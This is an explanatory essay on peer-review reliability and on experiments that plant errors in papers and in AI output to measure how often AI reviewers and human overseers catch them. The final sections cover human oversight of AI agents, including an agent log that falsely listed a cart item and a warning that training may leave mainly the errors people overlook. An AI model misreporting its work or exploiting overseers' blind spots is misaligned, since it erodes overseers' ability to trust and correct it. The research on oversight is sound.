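The likelihood ratio here is 0.10/0.25, or 0.4, so acceptance cuts the odds of a fatal flaw to two-fifths of what they were. A hoax can help us estimate the 0.10 chance that a fatally flawed paper is accepted, but not the 0.25 chance for a sound paper or how many submissions are flawed (20 in this example).

This is why a study of referees needs to include sound papers. If a second journal accepted 10% of all submissions by lottery, a hoaxer would succeed there as often as at the first journal. But its likelihood ratio would be 0.10 ÷ 0.10, or 1, so a reader could learn nothing about a paper's quality from its acceptance.

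The base rate of flawed submissions can matter more than the referees' skill. Suppose that 26% of the submissions were fatally flawed, the share of zombies that Carlisle found among trials with spreadsheets. With the same acceptance rates, the journal would accept 26 flawed papers and 185 others, so about 12% of what it published would be fatally flawed, even though its referees were as good as before.

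Rejection is weak evidence too. At the first journal, it multiplies the odds of a fatal flaw by only 1.2 (0.90 ÷ 0.75), because the journal rejects most papers for other reasons, such as being dull or outside its subject. When a selective journal rejects a hoax, we can't conclude that anyone noticed what was wrong with it.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 submissions have a fatal flaw, and a reviewer rejects all 1,000. If we treat each flaw as a planted error and each rejection as a report of one, the reviewer has caught all 20 errors but also raised 980 false alarms. These rejections don't help the editor tell the flawed papers from the rest, so a catch rate means little without a false alarm rate.

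### Published papers, submitted again

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, ran something close to the missing comparison by submitting papers that referees had already approved, rather than bad ones. They chose 12 articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, each from a different well-regarded journal. These journals rejected about 80% of submissions and let referees see who the authors were. Peters and Ceci replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier.

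Only three of the 38 editors and referees recognised an article, which ended the test for three of the 12 articles. The journals rejected eight of the other nine. Sixteen of the 18 referees had advised rejection, often for what they called serious methodological flaws.

These rejections may have been false alarms, or the new referees may have found real flaws that the first ones missed. At least one set of referees was probably wrong about many of the papers, but the results don't show which.

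In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary on the experiment, Armstrong (1982) noted that one acceptance in nine (11%) was not significantly different from the journals' usual rate of about 20%. If each paper had a 20% chance, one acceptance or none would happen 44% of the time. The papers therefore had no visible advantage over ordinary submissions, even though the same journals had accepted them before. Armstrong wrote that this would make reviewing a game of chance, but he thought bias against unknown authors and institutions was the better explanation.

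The two referees who recommended acceptance were both reading the same paper, which counts against pure chance. If the favourable reports had been scattered at random among the 18 referees, the chance of this would have been one in 17. The referees were presumably responding to something they could both see, perhaps the quality of the paper or the name at the top. Armstrong suspected the name. The accepted paper's invented author was originally supposed to be from the University of North Dakota, which eight of nine colleagues he asked thought the most prestigious of the institutions used. But this is weak evidence, because a second paper supposedly from the same university was rejected.

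People who knew how journals worked did not expect this result. Armstrong described the experiment to 22 professors, 14 of whom were editors or associate editors of leading journals, and asked them to predict the outcome. On average, they expected the journals to recognise 66% of the papers (the true figure was 25%) and to reject 42% of those they reviewed (it was 89%).

Nine papers are a very small sample, and nobody outside the project could check them because Peters and Ceci had promised some journals confidentiality. Armstrong complained that readers could not see which articles they had used or what the referees had written. He also wanted someone to repeat the experiment at journals that hide authors' names, which would help separate chance from bias.

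### Two committees for one paper

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has carried out a larger test of consistency. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review each of them. They revisited the results seven years later. According to Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 166 papers completed the process:

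| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 21 |
| First committee rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers (26%), and most of their agreement was about what to reject. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other one accepted, so a different committee would have changed about half of the papers in the conference programme.

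The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. They did not tell the committees that anyone else was reviewing the same papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of the papers (23%). On average, each committee accepted 22.7% of the papers. Two committees that each accepted 22.7% at random would disagree on 35% of the papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so the real committees disagreed about a third less often than they would have by chance.

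In 2021, one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, almost the same share as in 2014, and accepted 14.9% of those that the other rejected. The committees disagreed more about which papers were outstanding enough for a talk or a special mention. One picked 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

The experiment had some weaknesses. The authors knew they had two sets of reviewers, and some focused on answering whichever set seemed friendlier, which may have changed some decisions. The organisers also counted 118 papers as agreements because the authors had withdrawn them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rate would be 27%.

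These results give a rough idea of what Peters and Ceci should have found. If psychology journals were as consistent as NeurIPS, each of the nine published articles would have had about an even chance of a second acceptance, and one acceptance or none would happen only about 2% of the time. NeurIPS hid the authors' names in 2021 and the psychology journals did not, so the difference fits Armstrong's suspicion that unknown names put the referees off. But the experiments took place in different fields almost 40 years apart, and the psychology articles were no longer new when the second referees saw them.

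Reviewers can disagree without anyone having missed an error. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, and got answers about 99 of the 203. In 48% of the answers, the senior reviewers described the paper as borderline. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

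Cortes and Lawrence reached a similar conclusion from the 2014 scores. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: a quality that all reviewers of the paper could see, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed differences in leniency, the shared part and the personal part each accounted for about half of the variation. Much of the personal part may be about whether an idea is interesting, and two careful experts can disagree about that without either making a mistake.

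In some cases, though, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work that was too similar. The 2021 conference had promised to accept any paper that either committee chose unless the other found a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers because of such a flaw, including one that the other committee had picked for special mention.

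Those four papers give a minimum for how often this happens. The two sets of committees made 401 acceptances between them, and at least four of these (1%) were of papers the organisers finally judged fatally flawed. (The similarity to the 0.8% in the invented example is a coincidence.) The true share could be much higher, because nobody would have noticed a flaw that both committees missed. We also can't calculate a catch rate from the four papers, because the organisers didn't count the fatal flaws that both committees found.

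Cortes and Lawrence warn that reviewers can be consistent without being correct. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Likewise, two committees with the same blind spot would both accept the same hoax, so agreement between reviewers may reflect a shared prejudice as easily as good judgement.

To see whether the reviewers had been right, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers since 2014. Among 414 accepted papers, scores were not significantly related to citations. Among the roughly 680 rejected papers they could trace to another publication, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and a paper can be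 influential and wrong. Although half the programme would have changed, we can't infer that a hoax has an even chance of getting in, because most of the papers in that half were presumably respectable work competing for limited places.

### When one failure is enough

The grievance-studies authors had an answer to critics who complained about rates and comparisons. They wrote in Areo that they should not have been able to publish even one paper so bad in a reputable journal, let alone seven. One example is enough for this argument, as it is for Mounk's defence of the project. A single worthless paper that gets published refutes the claim that peer review keeps all of them out, no matter how many attempts the hoaxer made or how they chose the journal.

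One known failure is enough to justify another safeguard when a failure would do great harm. Suppose that reviewers pass a dangerous error once in 1,000 decisions. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A failure rate of one in 1,000 may be intolerable if the error is a false result that leads doctors to give thousands of patients a harmful drug. People who had assumed that the rate was zero would have good reason to act after learning of one case, without waiting for an exact figure.

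Selection is also a weaker objection when the concern is fraudsters who will try repeatedly. Like a hoaxer, a fraudster can send a paper to seven journals and needs only one to accept it. The 52% chance of success exaggerates how careless each journal is, but it is the fraudster's actual chance of getting published if each journal is wrong 10% of the time. Many of the trials in which Carlisle found false data later appeared in other journals.

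But an existence proof doesn't show whether reviewers fail one time in ten or one in 10,000, and most decisions about peer review depend on the difference. Suppose the journal with 1,000 submissions made its referees stricter, so that it accepted 5% of flawed papers instead of 10%, and 20% of the others instead of 25%. It would publish one fewer flawed paper and 49 fewer of the others. That might be worthwhile for a journal of drug trials but not for a journal of literary theory. Rejected papers can also be submitted elsewhere, which makes turning away good work less harmful but gives the flawed paper another chance too.

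The example also has to show a clear failure by the reviewers it is used to judge. No referee had read "Rooter" when it was accepted, and critics dispute how bad the accepted grievance-studies papers were. The four papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2021 are better examples. Nobody wrote them to deceive, and an expert committee had reviewed and accepted each one before a second committee, reviewing the same text, found a flaw that the organisers considered fatal.

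## Do AI reviewers find planted errors, and do several reviewers find what one misses?

The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 rejected four papers because one of the two committees reviewing them had found a fatal flaw that the other had missed. Few journals could recruit a second set of referees for every paper, but a language model can review one in a couple of minutes for less than a dollar. Researchers have therefore begun planting errors in papers to see how many one AI reviewer reports, and whether several AI reviewers find more.

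### One hundred errors in ten papers

The test most like the *BMJ* trials is Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (November 2026). He planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers, using a list of 62 kinds of error that ranged from wrong statistics to unjustified causal claims. AI models found his first set too easily, so he made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting text instead of changing it. For example, he removed the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

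He ran general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. An AI judge decided which of their comments matched a planted error. ("Reasoning" and "thinking" are settings that let a model work through a problem at length before it answers.)

| System | Run in 2026 | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 |
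| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | March | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | June | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | March | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | June | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | March | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 | June | 30 | 125 |

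Together the systems caught 93 errors and missed seven, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the authors' preregistration (a plan filed before the study) and their statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion. No system flagged either omission, though without this information a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

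Systems that made more comments tended to catch more errors. GPT-5.5 without reasoning made about 70 comments per paper and caught six or seven of the ten planted errors. Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were false alarms and how many described real faults in the original papers, so his results don't show how much sorting an editor would have to do. He only spot-checked the planted errors and the AI judge's decisions, and he warns that a gap of a few errors between two systems means little.

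### False alarms on clean copies

A second test from November 2026 did measure false alarms. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, took 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all posted after the models' training data ended, so that no model could have memorized them. They made four copies of each paper. One was clean, and the other three usually had four errors each: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind. They planted 357 errors in total and graded each as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might be a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the main text, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100.

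The researchers' own system, SKEPTHICAL, combines models from three companies, retrieves the papers that an author cites and checks calculations with code. The researchers compared it with single models given either one sentence of instructions or a much longer prompt. The false-alarm figures in the table are the share of a system's comments on the clean copies that were clearly wrong, according to AI judges and some automatic checks.

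| System and length of instructions | Caught, astrophysics | Caught, machine learning | False alarms, astrophysics | False alarms, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKEPTHICAL | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, 471 words | 68.9% | 76.1% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, 5,946 words | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
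| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5,946 words | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |

The 471-word prompt listed four kinds of error to look for. GPT-5.5 caught more of these errors with it than with a one-sentence prompt, but the share of false alarms about doubled. On astrophysics papers, SKEPTHICAL caught about as many errors as GPT-5.5 with the longer prompt and raised far fewer false alarms, but it cost several times as much to run. Comments about mathematics were the least reliable, with judges rejecting 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

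Blatant errors were usually easier to catch than subtle ones. In astrophysics, the systems caught an average of 9% of the subtle citation errors and 24% of the blatant ones. But they caught more of the subtle general errors than of the clear ones (54% against 41%), because the subtle ones were trivial mistakes such as typos, which can be easy to spot, while the clear ones were more serious problems such as a mismatch between the methods and the results.

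To check the AI judges, one of the researchers marked every review of one astrophysics paper without seeing the judges' decisions. The researcher agreed with the judges on 127 of 132 decisions about whether a system had caught an error. In the other five, the judges had counted a catch that the researcher rejected, so the published catch rates may be slightly too high. Nobody checked the judges' decisions about false alarms in this way.

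In *SciReview*, another test of AI reviewers, experts planted conceptual errors in research write-ups from their own fields. GPT-5.4 had the highest average catch rate, 62%, but its score fell to 10% when a single false alarm counted as failing the whole text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under the same rule. GPT-5.4 might therefore suit an author who wants every possible problem listed better than an editor who has to act on each comment.

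### Why catch rates differ so much

A third test found almost the same top detection rate as Litvak's. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (June 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. The best system was OpenAIReview, an open-source tool that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. Using GPT-5.5, it caught 71.6% of the errors. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% when given the same papers with a single prompt.

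Detection rates were much lower in other tests. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, made 713 flawed versions of machine-learning papers, each with one error that undermined a central claim, and asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain it. GPT-5 did best, with the right passage among its first ten in 39.1% of cases. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open-weight models on 145 errors in 55 manuscripts. The models caught 12.1% of the errors with ordinary instructions and 22.2% when told to check claims against the results and figures.

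Detection rates for logical errors were also low. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. Its own system, which logs claims to check as it reads, caught 27%. The best of the other systems caught 21%, although it ran on a model about 50 times as large. Models can apparently learn to write reviews without learning to check papers. Two models trained to imitate human reviews caught 2% and 5%, and two small models trained for reviewing, tested by Zubeldia and colleagues, caught less than 3% of the errors in either field.

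| Test | Planted errors per paper | Best catch rate | What counted as a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 | 71% | An AI judge matched a comment to the error |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Usually 4 | 71% and 81% | A majority of three AI judges matched the review to the error |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Several | 72% | A comment quoted the altered passage and explained the error |
| Xi and colleagues | 1 | 39% | One of ten listed passages contained the error |
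| Alharbi | About 3 | 25% | A comment gave the error's place and nature, with evidence |
| Fang and colleagues | 1 | 27% | The review listed the error as a weakness |

The models account for part of the difference, since only the first three tests included GPT-5.5. The kind of error matters too. OpenAIReview caught 85% of the flaws that Nguyen and colleagues planted in experiments but only 47% of their small changes to equations. Some of those changes may not have been errors. When the researchers checked 40 of their planted errors by hand, they judged that two were not errors and five were ambiguous. Most of these seven involved altered numbers or claims about results.

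The catch rate depends partly on what counts as a catch. In the test by Xi and colleagues, GPT-5's rate falls from 39.1% to 19.2% if only its first three passages are counted instead of its first ten. In the test by Fang and colleagues, the system sometimes logged an error but left it out of the final review, which counted as a miss.

The number of errors per paper probably also matters. Reviewer3 usually gives only five to ten comments that it ranks as most important, so it has little room to report ten planted errors along with the faults a paper already had. A single planted error can also be left out if the reviewer ranks the paper's other weaknesses as more important. None of these tests varied the number of errors while keeping everything else the same, so the size of this effect is unknown. Zubeldia and colleagues found that a blatant error in the same copy made no measurable difference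 to whether a system caught the others. Knowing that a system had found one error also did little to help them predict whether it would find the next. Unlike Greenhalgh, then, AI reviewers don't seem to stop after the first fatal flaw.

### Missing text is harder to notice than wrong text

A reviewer can check a wrong number against the rest of the paper, but to notice a missing sentence, they have to know it should be there. Models have trouble spotting missing text even when they can see the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a poem, a list of numbers or some computer code, and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, scored 69.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. When the researchers added lines to poems and code instead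 of removing them, the three models they tested scored at least 86.

The added lines came from Harry Potter books, which makes them easy to spot in a poem or a program, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each word in a text to the others, because a deleted line leaves nothing for the model to relate to. Scores rose by an average of 35.7% when the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing. This fits their explanation, but a marker also shows the model where to look.

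*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in models that check medical notes. The models read the transcript of a consultation and scored two versions of the doctor's note, one of them flawed. They usually gave the flawed note the lower score if something had been added or altered (0.79 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). If something was missing, they did little better than chance (0.50 to 0.63).

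Rewording the instructions and letting several models vote did not solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. One version of this method flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones. The junior researchers who used COBPeer also did well by answering one narrow question at a time. A journal could give an AI reviewer a similar list of what a paper should report, but this would help only with items that somebody had thought to list.

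People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. But the ordinary referees in the COBPeer study rarely pointed out missing information, although nobody had asked them to look for it.

### How much pooling helps

The arithmetic is the same as for a hoaxer who tries several journals. Suppose that each reviewer independently has a probability p of catching a certain error. The chance that n reviewers all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the catch rate after pooling:

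```
chance that at least one of n reviewers catches the error = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

In the *BMJ* training trial, referees caught an average of 29% of the errors in the first paper. Three independent referees who each caught that share would together catch about 64% (1 − 0.71³).

If independent reviewers have different catch rates, the chance that they all miss an error is the product of their separate miss rates. For the eleven systems in Litvak's table, this is 0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × … × 0.70, or about 0.00015, so we would expect all eleven to miss about 0.015 of the 100 errors. They all missed seven, more than 400 times as many. Nguyen and colleagues pooled six models that used OpenAIReview. If the models were independent, together they would miss 0.7% of the errors, but they missed 16.7%.

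One reason is that errors differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of a paper's errors are fairly easy, so that each referee has a 58% chance of catching any one of them, and that nobody can catch the other half. Each referee still catches 29% of all the errors on average, but three together catch only about 46%, and a thousand could not catch more than 50%. The formula is wrong here, even though the referees never influence each other, because it uses the average catch rate, which isn't the rate for any particular error.

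The other reason is that reviewers can share a blind spot. Models that learned from similar text in similar ways may overlook the same errors, even ones that others would find easily. Counting the models' misses isn't enough to tell a shared blind spot from a difficult error. Researchers would have to give the same errors to a different kind of reviewer, such as a person. If careful psychologists easily noticed the seven deletions that every system missed, the cause would be a blind spot in the models.

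When Litvak reran the general-purpose models three times, they caught no additional errors, although he did not try settings that would make their answers vary more. If three runs of GPT-5.5 were independent, they would together catch about 98% of the errors in his test.

Combining different systems adds more. Two of the best systems in the astrophysics test, SKEPTHICAL and a version of Claude that could run its own code, caught 71% and 61% of the errors. Zubeldia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between the errors they caught, so together they would catch about 83%, compared with 89% if they were independent. In Litvak's test, Refine.ink caught fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and cost about $50 a paper instead of 30 cents, but it added more to what GPT-5.5 had found than any other system did. Pooling all the systems reduced the number of missed errors from 29 to seven, so pooling can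 be very useful even when the formula greatly overestimates the benefit.

Human referees may repeat each other's criticisms less than AI reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, while those from two human referees overlapped by 3%. This suggests that a second person would add more new points than a second model. But these papers had no planted errors, and two people can raise different points because their interests differ, even if neither missed a serious flaw.

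Pooling reviews also increases false alarms. If each of three independent reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly criticising a certain sound claim, the chance that at least one does is 27%. An editor could cut this to about 3% by acting only on complaints that at least two of the three make. But if each reviewer catches 29% of the errors, at least two would agree on only about 20% of them, so the editor would act on fewer real errors than with one reviewer.

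### Can we compare these results with the human trials?

The best AI systems caught about 70% of the planted errors in several tests, while referees in the *BMJ* and migraine trials caught roughly a quarter to a third of the serious ones. But the AI systems and the referees reviewed different papers, and the experimenters chose how hard the errors were to find, so these figures don't establish that AI reviewers are more than twice as good. If Litvak had kept his first, easier set of errors, his AI reviewers would have scored close to 100%.

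The reviewers also had different tasks. A referee advising an editor has little reason to list 70 complaints. Researchers asked the AI systems to find as many problems as possible, or at least did not penalize them for long lists. In most of these tests, AI models also helped to plant the errors, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that such errors may be easy for other models to detect.

There is better evidence on how human and AI comments compare on the same real papers. For the study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human referee of each paper. However, the AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, while the human referees made about nine on average, and a reviewer who makes fewer criticisms can choose the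 strongest. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated referees. The study measured the quality of reviewers' criticisms, but not what share of a paper's errors they found.

People and models also tend to notice different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared the comments on 70 machine-learning papers and found that human referees wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about broad questions such as novelty. The AI systems concentrated on claims, experiments and mathematics. Combining a human review with an AI review may therefore be more useful than combining two human reviews or two AI reviews.

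Most referees in the *BMJ* training trial missed most of the errors but still advised rejection. The two models that Alharbi tested also missed most of the errors, but they were lenient. Without the figures, they gave average scores of 7.0 to 7.2 out of 10 to every group of papers, including those that human referees had scored at 3.4. Stronger models may be better judges. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker of two papers 83% of the time, with quality measured roughly by citations, awards and referees' scores.

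Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones that got past referees. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes a test by Alexis Akira Toda, who gave several models four published papers in economic theory, each with an error he had helped to identify or correct. No model found a true error without substantial help from him. Four papers is a very small sample, and errors that survived publication are probably harder to find than average. Toda ran his test in the first half of 2026, and none of the tests described here includes the stronger models released since then.

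The most direct comparison would be to give current models the three papers from the *BMJ* training trial and have people mark the reviews in the same way. But the original articles are public, and some of the human referees found them. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which describes a test built from planted contradictions, argues that a reviewer can't find such errors directly by searching online. However, a system that found or remembered the original article could list the differences between the two versions without understanding why they were errors.

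## How well do people find planted errors in AI output?

A person who oversees an AI system is more likely to check a short answer or a block of code than a scientific paper, so trials that plant errors in this kind of work give more direct evidence about overseers than the journal trials do. The method, called seeding, comes from software engineering, where people have long put known defects into programs to see how many the inspectors find.

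Seeding can also show roughly how many real defects remain. Suppose an engineer plants 20 defects, and the inspectors find 10 of them along with 15 that were already there. If they found half of the real defects too, the program started with about 30 real defects and still contains about 15. The estimate works only if the planted defects are as hard to find as the real ones.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 defects in short Java and Python programs and had 29 developers review the programs. A few defects were serious bugs, such as a converter that used base 8 where it needed base 16. Most were problems like duplicated code or a comment that didn't match what the program did. Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the defects in a program.

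For other programs, the developers started from a review by ChatGPT, which on average had listed 42% of the defects. They still found a median of 50%, and the review saved them no time. If they had searched as well as before and added whatever ChatGPT had found independently, they should have found about 70%. Instead they concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. They also reported more problems (11.8 per review, compared with 7.7), but two outside developers judged most of ChatGPT's additional complaints fairly minor.

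### Misleading summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes a similar test on summaries. The participants were labelers, people paid to write and judge text for training AI models. A labeler wrote an honest summary of some aspect of a text, then a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to notice, and described the flaw for the researchers. Other labelers listed every fault they could find in one of the summaries. Some also saw eight criticisms written by a model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

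Labelers without help found the intended flaw 27% of the time, and those with help 45%. They had no time limit, and the researchers had told them to be thorough, so few can have stopped early in the way Greenhalgh described. But the researchers also told them to read only as much of the text as they needed, which may have made them miss some flaws.

The person who wrote each misleading summary judged whether the criticisms of it were valid. The valid share was almost the same without the model's help (73%) and with it (71%). But labelers with help wrote more criticisms, and the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. These figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

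### Bugs in ChatGPT's code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried this with code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers used many of these bugs to train a model, CriticGPT, to criticise code, and kept others for testing.

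Contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They could run it and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the paper plots the catch rates without giving percentages. The bugs had been chosen partly because an AI critic could miss them, which should have put the models at a disadvantage.

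McAleese and colleagues thought the difference was mainly due to contractors making fewer comments, and less to gaps in their knowledge or the difficulty of the bugs. They also found that reviews with more claims were more likely to catch a bug.

The models also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did, and ChatGPT reported more than CriticGPT. The researchers then tested teams, in which a contractor could delete or add to CriticGPT's comments. This test used bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that another contractor had already noticed. The teams' reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and more thorough than those of people working alone. They contained fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than people's.

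In a smaller test, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution from two attempts at a hard programming problem, without running the code. The critic's comments made no significant difference. The critic also failed to find the bugs in these pairs, which the researchers had selected from a large number of generated solutions.

Seeding relies on planted bugs being about as hard to find as natural ones, but in these experiments they were harder to find than the natural bugs that contractors had caught. Those natural bugs were probably easier to find than average, though, since somebody had already noticed them. OpenAI also ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that a labeler had rated flawless. When the critic named a problem, contractors who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without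 a criticism, only 6% got a similarly low rating. Some contractors may have believed a false criticism, but the gap suggests that the first labelers had missed many real faults.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that training could leave mainly the mistakes that people overlook. If so, catch rates for planted errors will overstate how well people find the errors that survive training, which could be even harder to spot.

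### Checking an agent's work

People who oversee AI agents have whole tasks to check, not just single answers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them with. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

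In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. People spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the task when they missed a defect, compared with 10.8 minutes when they succeeded. This doesn't show that more time would have helped, because anyone who found a defect also needed time to fix it. Success rates also varied with the difficulty of the task, from 8% on one to 75% on another.

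Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking an agent that uses a web browser. One participant, asked to order a pizza, added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed all three items as in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart contained only two. The researchers later designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so the researchers could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

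### More catches, more false alarms, or both?

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to help people fact-check at Google DeepMind. Careful raters had already labelled 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate. The errors were made by the models, not planted. People recruited online judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, at about 25 sentences an hour. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% correctly, but did worse than people on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest.

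The researchers then gave different groups of people different parts of the AI fact-checker's work. On those 280 sentences, people without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only its search results and quotations from web pages were right 73.3% of the time, a small but statistically significant gain. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did worse than people without help when it was wrong, so they showed no significant gain overall.

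| Experiment | Kind of help | Effect on catches | Effect on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | A model's criticisms | Rose from 27% to 45% | Rose in number, but not as a share of criticisms |
| McAleese and colleagues | CriticGPT's comments | Reviews became more thorough | Rose |
| Tufano and colleagues | ChatGPT's review | None (50% both times) | More minor complaints, most of them not strictly false |
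| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3% | Counted within accuracy |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | A clearer display | Faster, but little change in accuracy | Counted within accuracy |

When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with raters who had more practice, raters without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly. On the hard sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, made raters less accurate.

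Wrong AI advice can make even experienced reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

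People may resist bad advice better if they make up their own minds first. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score educational videos, then showed them an AI system's scores for the same videos. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They analysed 26 of these and excluded the other eight, because experts had not clearly agreed on the right score or nobody could check it from the video alone. They had warned the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. Raters disagreed with the false scores 44% of the time and with correct ones 10% of the time, and seldom changed their own scores in either case. The AI also detected an error that all 12 raters had missed, in a biology video that put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division.

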